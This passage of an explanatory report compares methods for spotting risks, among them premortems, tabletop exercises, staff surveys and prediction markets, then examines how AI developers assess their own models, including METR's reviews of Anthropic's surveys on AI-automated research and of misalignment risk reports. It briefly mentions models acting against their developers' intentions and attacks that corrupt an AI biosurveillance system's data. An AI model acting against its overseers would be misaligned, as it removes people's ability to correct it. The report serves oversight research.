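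Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to Collins's summary, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

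This is good evidence that a premortem makes people less sure of a plan, but weaker evidence that it reduces overconfidence, because nobody knows whether the lockdown plan would have worked. If the plan was sound, the students who lost the most confidence made the biggest mistake. The students' confidence also recovered after they wrote down untested solutions, and a company's staff could easily be reassured in the same way.

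In a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior faculty members scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the unexpected dangers that planners had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. This is the most useful of the experiments for an organisation, although it had only about 17 to 25 teams.

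Premortems may also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding, but they also blamed more of the failure on outside causes such as the weather or bad luck. These were individuals thinking about their own results, and a team might behave differently. A facilitator can guard against the problem with little effort by asking everyone to include at least two causes that the company could have prevented.

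It may not matter much whether people do a premortem together or alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no significant difference in confidence between students who did one in a group and those who did one individually. But the experiment had only 43 students, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The largest set of results from real projects comes from Savannah River, where EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems. They took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks, between 11 and 60 per session. Of 425 risks that later appeared in projects' official risk registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortem. This figure overstates the technique's value because the premortem came first and was credited even with risks that a later review would have found. Risk registers also list what people expect to go wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how well premortems predicted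 actual problems.

None of this work tracked whether organisations' plans failed less often after a premortem. The case for holding one is that it takes half a day and worked better, in one reasonably realistic experiment, than the brainstorming session most teams would otherwise hold.

### Scenario workshops

Unlike a premortem, which starts from one plan, a scenario workshop starts from changes in the wider world. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes a common procedure. Participants choose the two developments that matter most and are hardest to predict, combine them into four possible futures, write a short story about how each could come about, and discuss the dangers in each.

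The company with the account agent might ask whether criminals will have equally capable agents, and whether the law will require companies to refund every customer who loses money to fraud. If both happen, the main danger may be thousands of small, automated and plausible refund claims a day. Participants in the premortem were thinking of a single fraudster and might have missed this.

Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true, and that the choice of developments depends heavily on who takes part. Organisers can ask outsiders to check the scenarios. In *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti built three scenarios of AI-driven attacks from a review of 18 studies and a search for early signs of change, then interviewed experts about how plausible the scenarios were.

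Workshops typically go wrong when participants start to treat the most convincing scenario as a forecast. Each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. If there is a 20% chance that criminals will target the agent and a 30% chance that such an attack would get past its checks, the scenario in which both happen has a probability of only 6%. Writing several scenarios helps, because participants find it harder to treat them all as forecasts.

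### Fishbone diagrams and causal maps

Once a team has found a danger, it can use a fishbone diagram to trace its causes. The danger goes at the head of the fish, and categories such as people, methods, equipment and management form the bones. For each category, participants keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful.

For example, the head might be "the agent pays refunds to fraudsters". Under "people", participants write that staff approve refunds without reading them. They ask why, and answer that each person gets 300 requests a shift. They ask why again, and answer that the company cut the team when it bought the agent. When they ask a third time, they answer that the company had budgeted for savings from the first day. The company could therefore delay the staff cuts, a remedy participants would have missed if they had stopped at the careless employee.

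Koessler and Schuett like the method's simplicity but point out that it misses any cause that fits none of its categories and can't represent causes that reinforce each other. On complex subjects, it may only organise what people already know.

A causal map can show causes that reinforce each other. Participants write down events, group related ones, and draw an arrow from each event to those it makes more or less likely. Then they look for loops and for events with many arrows. For example, if the agent locks customers out of their accounts by mistake, more of them call. Staff who are busy answering calls spend less time checking the agent, so it makes more mistakes. A fishbone diagram would show this as a chain with a beginning and an end, but the map shows that a small problem could grow by itself.

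A map can easily become too tangled for anyone but its makers to understand, and the thickness of a line reflects likelihood only if someone has estimated it. A facilitator can ask the group to choose the one loop or event that most needs attention and copy it onto a separate page.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator reveals the emergency in stages. For the account agent, the scenario might begin at 16:40 on a Friday, when a customer complains that a refund has gone to a stranger. Ten minutes later there are 40 such complaints. Then the group learns that the engineer who knows the agent best is on a flight, and a journalist calls. An observer notes who made each decision, how long it took and what information was missing. In the debriefing, the group uses these notes to list the gaps, and gives each one a deadline and a person responsible for fixing it.

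Participants tend to say how they would solve a problem without checking that they could. Someone says, "We'd switch it off," and the discussion moves on. The facilitator should ask who would do that, with which password, and whether that person can log in right now. It also helps if someone other than the emergency plan's author writes the scenario, since the author may unintentionally choose an emergency that the plan covers.

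There is little good evidence on whether tabletop exercises improve later performance. Real emergencies are rare, and organisations that rehearse for them probably differ in other ways from those that don't. Organisers often ask participants afterwards whether they feel better prepared, but people can feel this way without responding any better. Hospitals have long experience with such exercises. An abstract from a 2010 conference on emergencies, printed alongside *Vaccine purchasing for an influenza pandemic* (2010), describes a committee that visits hospitals months before a drill, comments on their plans for a sudden influx of injured people, and then designs the drill to test those plans. The committee also developed a tabletop simulation. The practice is sensible, but the abstract does not measure its effect.

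A company with many shifts could test whether tabletop exercises improve skills. It would hold one for a randomly chosen half of the shifts, run an unannounced drill for all of them three months later, and compare how long the two groups took to switch the agent off. Without such results, the best reason to hold a tabletop exercise is that it exposes gaps, such as nobody on duty having the password, which the company can fix whether or not anyone's skills have improved.

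### From useful capability to misuse to mitigation

An organisation that runs separate exercises on benefits, threats and safeguards can end up with three lists that don't fit together. Violet teaming is meant to prevent this. The name comes from red teaming, in which people play the attacker, and blue teaming, in which they work on the defence. Violet teaming also covers the laws, habits and institutions around the technology.

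*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for biosurveillance, the continuous testing of samples from people and the environment for dangerous microbes. Experts worked in groups of four or five. The organisers tried to give each group an expert in the technology, one in biosurveillance, one in security, and someone who had run or advised government programmes. Each group followed its own hypothetical AI capability through three sessions of about an hour each.

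In the first session, participants played advisers to the US Department of Defense and chose the capability that would help most. In the second, they played well-resourced attackers deciding whether that capability was worth acquiring. In the third, they played government officials who had to put it into use despite the weaknesses they had just found.

When the groups played attackers, they found that these particular capabilities would make designing a worse pathogen slower and more complicated, although the usual fear about AI in biology is that it will help people do this. They saw more promise in corrupting the data or hacking the system to create false alarms, which could distract from a real attack or destroy trust in the system. One group proposed dealing with a faked laboratory result by telephoning the laboratory to check it. In a different case, a group changed a promising proposal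 after policy experts pointed out that it needed legal powers the agency in the scenario did not have.

Batalis and colleagues think that telling participants about all three sessions at the start made them more candid about misuse, because they knew they would have a chance to fix what they found. When the scenario left details open, groups sometimes spent time arguing about what to focus on, but these open discussions also produced the most original ideas. Some conversations stayed vague because participants lacked a shared background.

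These are the organisers' own observations of one workshop, and no other groups did the same task in a different format. The mix of experts might have produced the same ideas in an ordinary meeting. Still, the sequence would be easy to copy. The company with the account agent could spend an hour on what the agent should do for customers, an hour on how a criminal would use the same powers, and an hour on how to keep the useful powers.

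### Anonymous staff surveys

A survey can reach people whom organisers would not invite to a workshop. It should be short and ask about respondents' own experience, such as "In the past month, have you approved a request from the agent without reading it?" It should also include an open question about what worries them most. Organisers who want probabilities have to ask how likely a defined event is within a defined period, as they would with a panel.

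Staff will not answer honestly if they think their manager can identify them. In a team of four, a job title and length of service are enough to identify someone. The organisers should therefore leave out questions about these details, or have an outsider collect the answers and report results only for groups of about ten or more.

For very sensitive questions, there is a method that protects respondents even from the people running the survey. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If T is the true share of people who would say "yes", then

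share answering "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × T

so T = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1

If 120 of 200 employees (60%) answer "yes", the estimate is that 20% really approve requests without reading them. Nobody can tell which of the 120 they are. The method makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Surveys often mislead because many people don't reply. Suppose that 60 of 200 employees answer an ordinary yes-or-no question and 18 of them, or 30%, say "yes". The true share among all staff could be anything from 9%, if the answer for everyone else is "no", to 79%, if it is "yes". Organisers can narrow this range by giving people time to answer during working hours and by following up with a random sample of those who didn't reply.

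### Internal prediction markets

In a prediction market, employees trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share costs 60 points and pays 100 when the agent launches on time, the market's estimate is 60%. An employee who thinks the true chance is 30% can profit by selling, which pushes the price down.

In a small company, there may be nobody to trade with, so a program can act as the buyer and seller. One common rule sets the price from the number of shares that the program has sold on each side:

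price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold, and b controls how many shares it takes to move the price. With b at 100 and no sales yet, the price is 50%. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can buy 85 "yes" shares, which raises the price to 70%. They would expect to lose money on any further shares, so they stop there, leaving the price equal to their estimate.

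In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a basic materials company. At all three, the markets beat the companies' experts. The Ford market's forecasts of weekly car sales had an average squared error 25% lower than the official forecaster's. If the two had been equally accurate, a gap that large would still have arisen by chance about one time in ten. Koch's market prices for outside events, such as commodity prices and elections, showed almost no bias.

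Employees were less objective about their own firm. In the version published in 2015, Cowgill and Zitzewitz call optimism at Google the most notable flaw in the markets. According to the 2013 version, it was strongest on whether projects would finish on schedule, which was what employees could influence most. Members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to trade optimistically, as did new employees. On days when Google's share price rose by 2%, the markets' prices for good outcomes were three to four percentage points higher than usual.

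The optimism faded over the two and a half years of data, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out. A company that opens a market for a single launch will not have that long, so the price will probably be too optimistic, particularly if most of the traders work on the project.

Markets are also poorly suited to rare threats. If a market puts the chance of a severe leak at 3% and an employee knows it is 1%, betting against the leak ties up 97 points for a year for an expected profit of two. Few will bother, so the price may stay wrong.

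Even an accurate prediction market can fail if decision-makers don't use its forecasts. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes launching the company's second market in 2020, where about 15,000 employees eventually placed bets. Managers who forecast the need for data centres mostly accepted that the market would improve accuracy, but they cared more about having a transparent process that worked with other teams' systems. In 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schwarz also ran a contest on language models. Participants forecast when Google would put such models into its own products, but he realised afterwards that executives had needed forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI. Organisers can avoid this by asking a decision-maker, before they open a market, what he or she would do differently if the forecast were 20% rather than 80%.

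### Hierarchy, fear and shared blind spots

At a conference in 2022, Klein showed an audience the agenda for his workshop on premortems and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott (2023) had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away, and only later realised that the silence was part of the lesson. The audience had come to learn how to criticise plans, and their jobs did not depend on Klein. An employee whose manager has just presented a launch plan has much more reason to keep quiet.

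Silent writing reduces the effect of hierarchy, because people write down their views before they hear what the manager thinks. In Klein's procedure, the project manager then reads out the first reason. This can show that criticism is welcome, but only if the reason is serious, such as "I set a launch date we couldn't meet". If the manager is likely to say something harmless, the facilitator should start with someone else. The facilitator should also come from outside the manager's department.

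Some people are afraid to raise a concern even when invited to. If the night-shift member thinks that the head of operations has ignored a safety rule, saying so aloud would identify both of them. The facilitator can instead collect typed slips before the meeting, shuffle them and read them out, or run an anonymous survey and bring the results to the premortem.

Neither remedy helps if none of the participants can see the problem. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other. Colleagues who share an office hear the same news and probably make the same mistakes. If the errors of eight such people have a correlation of 0.5, their average is less accurate than that of two independent people. Replacing three of the eight with people from other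 sites, recent customers or a security specialist from another firm would help more than inviting eight more from the same floor.

### Findings nobody acts on

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 people in total, who held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Gandhi likewise found that people who did a premortem were no more likely than others to take action to improve their results.

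The game developers may have found it easier to add a remedy to their plan than to drop a part they liked. The company with the account agent would face the same temptation if the safest remedy were to launch without the refund feature. Someone with the authority to remove that feature or postpone the launch should therefore attend the premortem. Within a week, that person should respond in writing to each of the top findings by accepting the remedy, choosing another or explaining why the company will tolerate the risk.

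Owners also need a date when someone will check what they have done. The hospital committee meets every two months to discuss problems from drills and real events, and can propose changes to the guidelines for serious ones. A company could hold its review two weeks before the launch and have each owner demonstrate their remedy. For instance, the night-shift member would switch off the agent while the others watched.

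## What AI companies do internally, and why it is studied less

Developers of advanced AI also examine what could go wrong with their own models, but outsiders mostly see only the conclusions. When Koessler and Schuett recommended Delphi panels, scenario workshops and fishbone diagrams to these companies in 2023, they could only assume that some companies already used some of these methods. In a survey they cite, 98% of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training one.

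Developers now publish more, mainly in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks. A system card accompanies a model and describes how the company tested it.

### Threat modelling in safety frameworks

In threat modelling, staff work out who or what could cause harm with a model, what steps that would take, and where a safeguard could interrupt those steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%.

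The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Companies concentrated on categories they had chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most scored near zero for committing to look for dangers outside those categories. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, which could leave staff with no rule for deciding whether a threat they had identified was acceptable.

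However, Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge that commitments on paper may not match practice. Credit for premortems, for example, would depend on whether a company wrote about them, not on whether it held them. The criteria also came from a risk management framework that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, had helped to write, so SaferAI was grading companies against its own standard. The low scores are good evidence that companies have published few commitments outsiders can hold them to, but weak evidence of how well staff look for threats.

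Companies also publish some of their threat modelling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support its case that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. One is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Readers can examine the pathways to harm that the staff chose. But to find out whether its staff missed any, Anthropic would need a second team to draw up its own list without seeing the first.

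### The forecasters OpenAI consulted

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside forecasters how the timing of the release, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that the release would intensify the race between developers and lower safety standards. According to the model's system card, OpenAI chose the forecasters for their records in forecasting competitions. They predicted that waiting a further six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the risk.

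This was a sensible use of forecasters, because the questions concerned choices that OpenAI still had to make. But the system card gave the direction of the forecasts without the probabilities, so readers could not score them. Even with probabilities, nobody could have checked the forecasts about a delay that did not happen.

### Asking staff whether a model could do their job

Anthropic has included staff surveys in its system cards since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The best documented survey is in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, later reviewed the survey and the conclusions Anthropic drew from it.

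Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It could no longer answer this with its automated tests, because the model scored near the maximum on most of them, so it relied mainly on the judgement of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

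Eleven employees chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its February 2026 risk report, the company wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and it judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low.

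METR (2026) discovered that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR then wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the error.

The form of the question was a bigger problem. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, all would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous, reassuring result even though every employee saw a serious possibility. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommends adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

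The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level "out or in", and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It would have been fairer to question some of the other eleven too, since they could also have misread the threshold.

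The survey also covered only 16 people. Five out of 16 is 31%, but if the 16 had been a random sample of a large staff, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 59%. Anthropic's rule for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, was roughly that most of those surveyed had to think it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job, and most had to put their own speed-up below threefold. Under such a rule, the five dissenters would not have changed the result even if they had all kept to their answers.

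A larger sample would not have helped if employees were wrong for the same reasons. METR doubted that people can judge well how much AI affects their work, because in its randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a field of research. The review came out on 8 May, around the end of the three months covered by the question. METR could therefore partly see how the employees' forecast had turned out, which Anthropic could not do when it made its decision in February.

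METR also objected that Anthropic had concluded too much from the answer. AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could become much faster.

### How fast was Anthropic's research accelerating?

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic thought at the time of its August risk report that AI systems improving themselves might start to become a problem once progress was twice as fast as it had been before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic judged that this had not happened yet, though it was less confident than before.

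The private version of Anthropic's report expressed more doubt than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

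From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because the threshold was 2. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.3 and 3. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 48% chance that the pace has already more than doubled. Readers told only that the figure is below two would not guess that the chance is so high.

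On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still rated the risk from automated AI research as low and said that METR's testing was consistent with this. By then METR had begun a much deeper investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigation lasted 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

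Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much the estimate depended on the data and assumptions. The "capability index" is a score that combines many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
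| Same index, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR team's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

METR also estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. Whether the company has crossed a threshold of 2 may therefore depend on whether it counts every cause of faster progress or only AI. The 80% figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

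### What insiders could see

Outsiders can date a model only from its release, but Anthropic knew when each of its models, including those it never released, had become available to most of its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The newer internal models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

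Insiders' impressions of their own productivity were much less useful. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain in someone's work need not speed up the whole company by nearly as much. If a share f of the time needed to develop a model goes on work that AI makes s times faster, and nothing else changes, then

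overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If s is 12 and f is 55%, development as a whole is only about twice as fast, because the other 45% of the time, such as waiting for a long training run, takes as long as before. Staff could therefore be right about their own work, or they could have overestimated the gain, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

Anthropic's records of its own output need the same caution. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

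### What outsiders corrected

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had been crossed, though she was giving her own reading of her colleagues' assessment.

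Anthropic's staff had written down that the pace might have doubled, but the public version left out this doubt. The same had happened in February, when the published summary reported a missing answer as a "no". In both cases, the outsiders accepted the main conclusion about risk but objected to how confidently the company had presented the evidence. An organisation that wants its internal estimates checked should therefore give the reviewer the original answers as well as the finished report.

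Outsiders also had to correct their views. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A panel of outside experts convened in the summer of 2026 might well have given a lower figure than Anthropic's staff, and one further from METR's eventual estimate.

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Later that month, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet the threshold, and Anthropic said it based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its statement is therefore a forecast, not a concession that METR was right about July. Outsiders could check the forecast later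 if Anthropic publishes comparable figures for those future models.

### What Anthropic redacted

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say that it had relied on redacted material but could not show that material, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

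The redactions covered some of the material a forecaster would most want to see. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. An outsider who thinks a shortage of computing power will soon slow progress therefore can't tell whether METR considered that argument properly.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If AI research is dangerously fast, publishing methods that speed it up could add to the danger. But the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted passage which reason applied. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A second reviewer with the same access but no ties to METR could test METR's interpretation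 without publishing the secrets.

An unredacted review is not necessarily more informative than a redacted one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. However, they worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they saw much less of the underlying evidence than the November team did.

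### Do internal exercises really get less attention?

Nobody seems to have measured how much less companies' internal exercises are studied than Delphi. A 2025 literature review found 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI published between 2014 and 2024. By comparison, there are nearly 20,000 articles on or using Delphi in general. No similar count exists for premortems, tabletop exercises or staff surveys about AI threats.

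Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that "comparatively little attention" has gone to how AI developers should check their own organisations. They are discussing internal audit, in which a team that reports to the board examines whether the company's controls work, and their remark is an assessment of the field rather than a count. Internal audits differ from premortems, but the remark fits the other evidence. Koessler and Schuett proposed exercises, Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and METR examined one company's survey and estimates. None of them tested whether exercises at AI companies find threats that staff would otherwise have missed.

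A fair comparison would also have to account for how many exercises take place. Suppose researchers run 15 panels and companies hold 300 workshops, and each group publishes 13 reports. A search of journals would show equal attention to both, although outsiders could learn from 87% of the panels and only 4% of the workshops. Calculating the percentage for workshops would require companies to disclose how many they had held.

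Researchers have tested premortems on students, weapons engineers and video game developers, and armies have run and written about wargames since the Prussian general staff adopted one in the 1820s. But there seems to be little research on how well such exercises work inside AI companies, where staff know the systems but may not be free to discuss them.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Confidentiality is the reason for the lack of study with the most direct evidence. Anthropic redacted METR's findings and gave commercial sensitivity as a reason, and METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement when it reviewed the February report. Gomez and colleagues explain that reviewers who see more technical detail can give better assurance, but each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. They suggest giving reviewers different levels of access or having them work in a secure room. Companies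 can still allow research on their internal forecasting, as Google, Ford and Koch Industries did when they let economists publish results from their prediction markets.

The evidence on legal exposure is weaker. Sarma and colleagues think that AI companies may be reluctant to measure or share how far AI has automated their research, partly because they worry about regulators and their reputations, and that each company has a reason to wait for the others to go first. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each breach of their own published frameworks, so developers have a reason to keep their commitments vague. It seems plausible that lawyers also discourage written premortems, since a record of staff warnings would look bad in court, but this is conjecture, and nobody has published evidence of an AI company cancelling an exercise for that reason.

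Researchers may also neglect AI companies' exercises because results from one organisation may not apply elsewhere. If a premortem reveals that only one engineer can switch off a particular system, other companies learn little from it. Researchers can still study the method, however. EFCOG could review 39 premortems at Savannah River together because they followed similar steps. This explanation is therefore speculative and not very convincing.

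Internal results also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days. METR's work took 11 weeks, or 70% of that interval, and a study that takes a year to reach a journal would appear about three models later. But panels on AI have the same problem, so this can't explain much of why internal exercises are studied less.

Many exercises, including premortems, produce nothing that researchers can score, and a survey answer of "below 50%" is too vague for a Brier score. This may make researchers less interested in studying the exercises, but that is conjecture, and researchers have run several large panels on catastrophes by 2100, which nobody will be able to score for decades either. Companies could largely fix the problem by asking staff for percentages on questions whose answers will be known within a few months.

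Conflicts of interest are a well-documented reason for caution. Google employees trading in prediction markets were too optimistic about their own projects, and Anthropic had a product to release when its survey took place. A company may also allow outside research only when it expects a favourable result, which would make the published cases unrepresentative. This doesn't always happen, since Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome finding. It is unknown whether researchers avoid the subject because they distrust company data.

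Academic incentives may also favour Delphi studies. A researcher can start one with a questionnaire and a list of email addresses, keep control of the data, and publish whatever the panel concludes. To study a company's premortems, the same researcher may have to negotiate for access and then let the company's lawyers read the draft. It would be natural to choose the panel, but the evidence for this explanation is only circumstantial. One test would be to ask researchers who run AI panels whether they have ever requested access to a company's internal exercises. Confidentiality would be the better explanation if most had asked and been refused, while academic incentives would be more likely to matter if few had asked.

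## Choosing a method, combining methods and acting on the result

Panels and internal exercises have different strengths, so an organisation should choose based on what it needs to find out. The table compares a panel of outsiders with internal exercises such as premortems and tabletop sessions.

| | Expert panel | Internal exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private information | Only what the organisation shares | Direct, though staff may keep quiet |
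| Independence | Fairly high if members have no stake and answer privately | Low, because participants examine their employer's plans |
| Time | Weeks or months | Usually hours or days |
| Cost | About $10,000 for SaferAI's ransom scenario | Mostly staff time: 24 working hours for eight people in a three-hour premortem |
| Output | Probabilities and quantities, with reasons | Threats, causes, gaps and remedies |
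| Can events score it? | Yes, if the questions are precise | Rarely, except for market prices and survey percentages |
| Likelihood of action | Low unless a decision-maker asked for the estimate | Higher if someone with authority attends |

The last row is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured how often organisations act on either kind of result.

Companies need a premortem when they are still looking for dangers, and a panel's probability estimate when they are deciding whether to pay for a safeguard. If a company would buy the safeguard whatever the panel's estimate, it doesn't need to pay for a panel. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use several techniques in any given situation because each one reveals only part of a risk.

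### Does the method affect accuracy?

In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) tested the four methods on the same questions. They divided 227 students into 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, and assigned 11 groups to each method. In nominal groups, which work much like the IDEA protocol, members make private estimates, discuss the questions face to face, and then make private estimates again. The Delphi groups had two rounds, and members saw one another's estimates and comments without names.

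Each group had an hour for ten factual questions with percentages as answers. One question stated that 4.1% of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and asked for the share in 2000.

| Method | Average error | Questions where it beat meetings | Questions where it lost to meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 points | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 points | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 points | 0 | 3 |
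| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 points | – | – |

Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of the meetings, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that significantly beat a plain average of the estimates its members had made beforehand.

The students' opinions of the methods differed more clearly. They rated nominal groups best on seven of eight measures, including cooperation and satisfaction, and markets worst on six. Delphi participants noticed the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers. These ratings may affect whether people accept a result, but Graefe and Armstrong knew of no evidence that satisfied groups are more accurate.

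The experiment is weak evidence about how companies should forecast AI threats, because the students, unlike a company's staff, had no bosses in the room, and none was likely to know something the others didn't. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse in a real organisation, but they did not test this. In a field experiment in Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems.

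An organiser can therefore choose among the structured methods mainly on practical grounds. Delphi suits a panel that has to explain its forecasts, because its members give written reasons, while a prediction market produces only a price. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, thought that these reasons would reassure people who are uncomfortable with the "black box" of a market.

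### Separating storytellers from forecasters

People who invent a disaster scenario may not be the best judges of how likely it is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose giving the two jobs to different people. They take their model from terrorism insurance in the United States, where a government programme gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the insurers had to estimate their losses.

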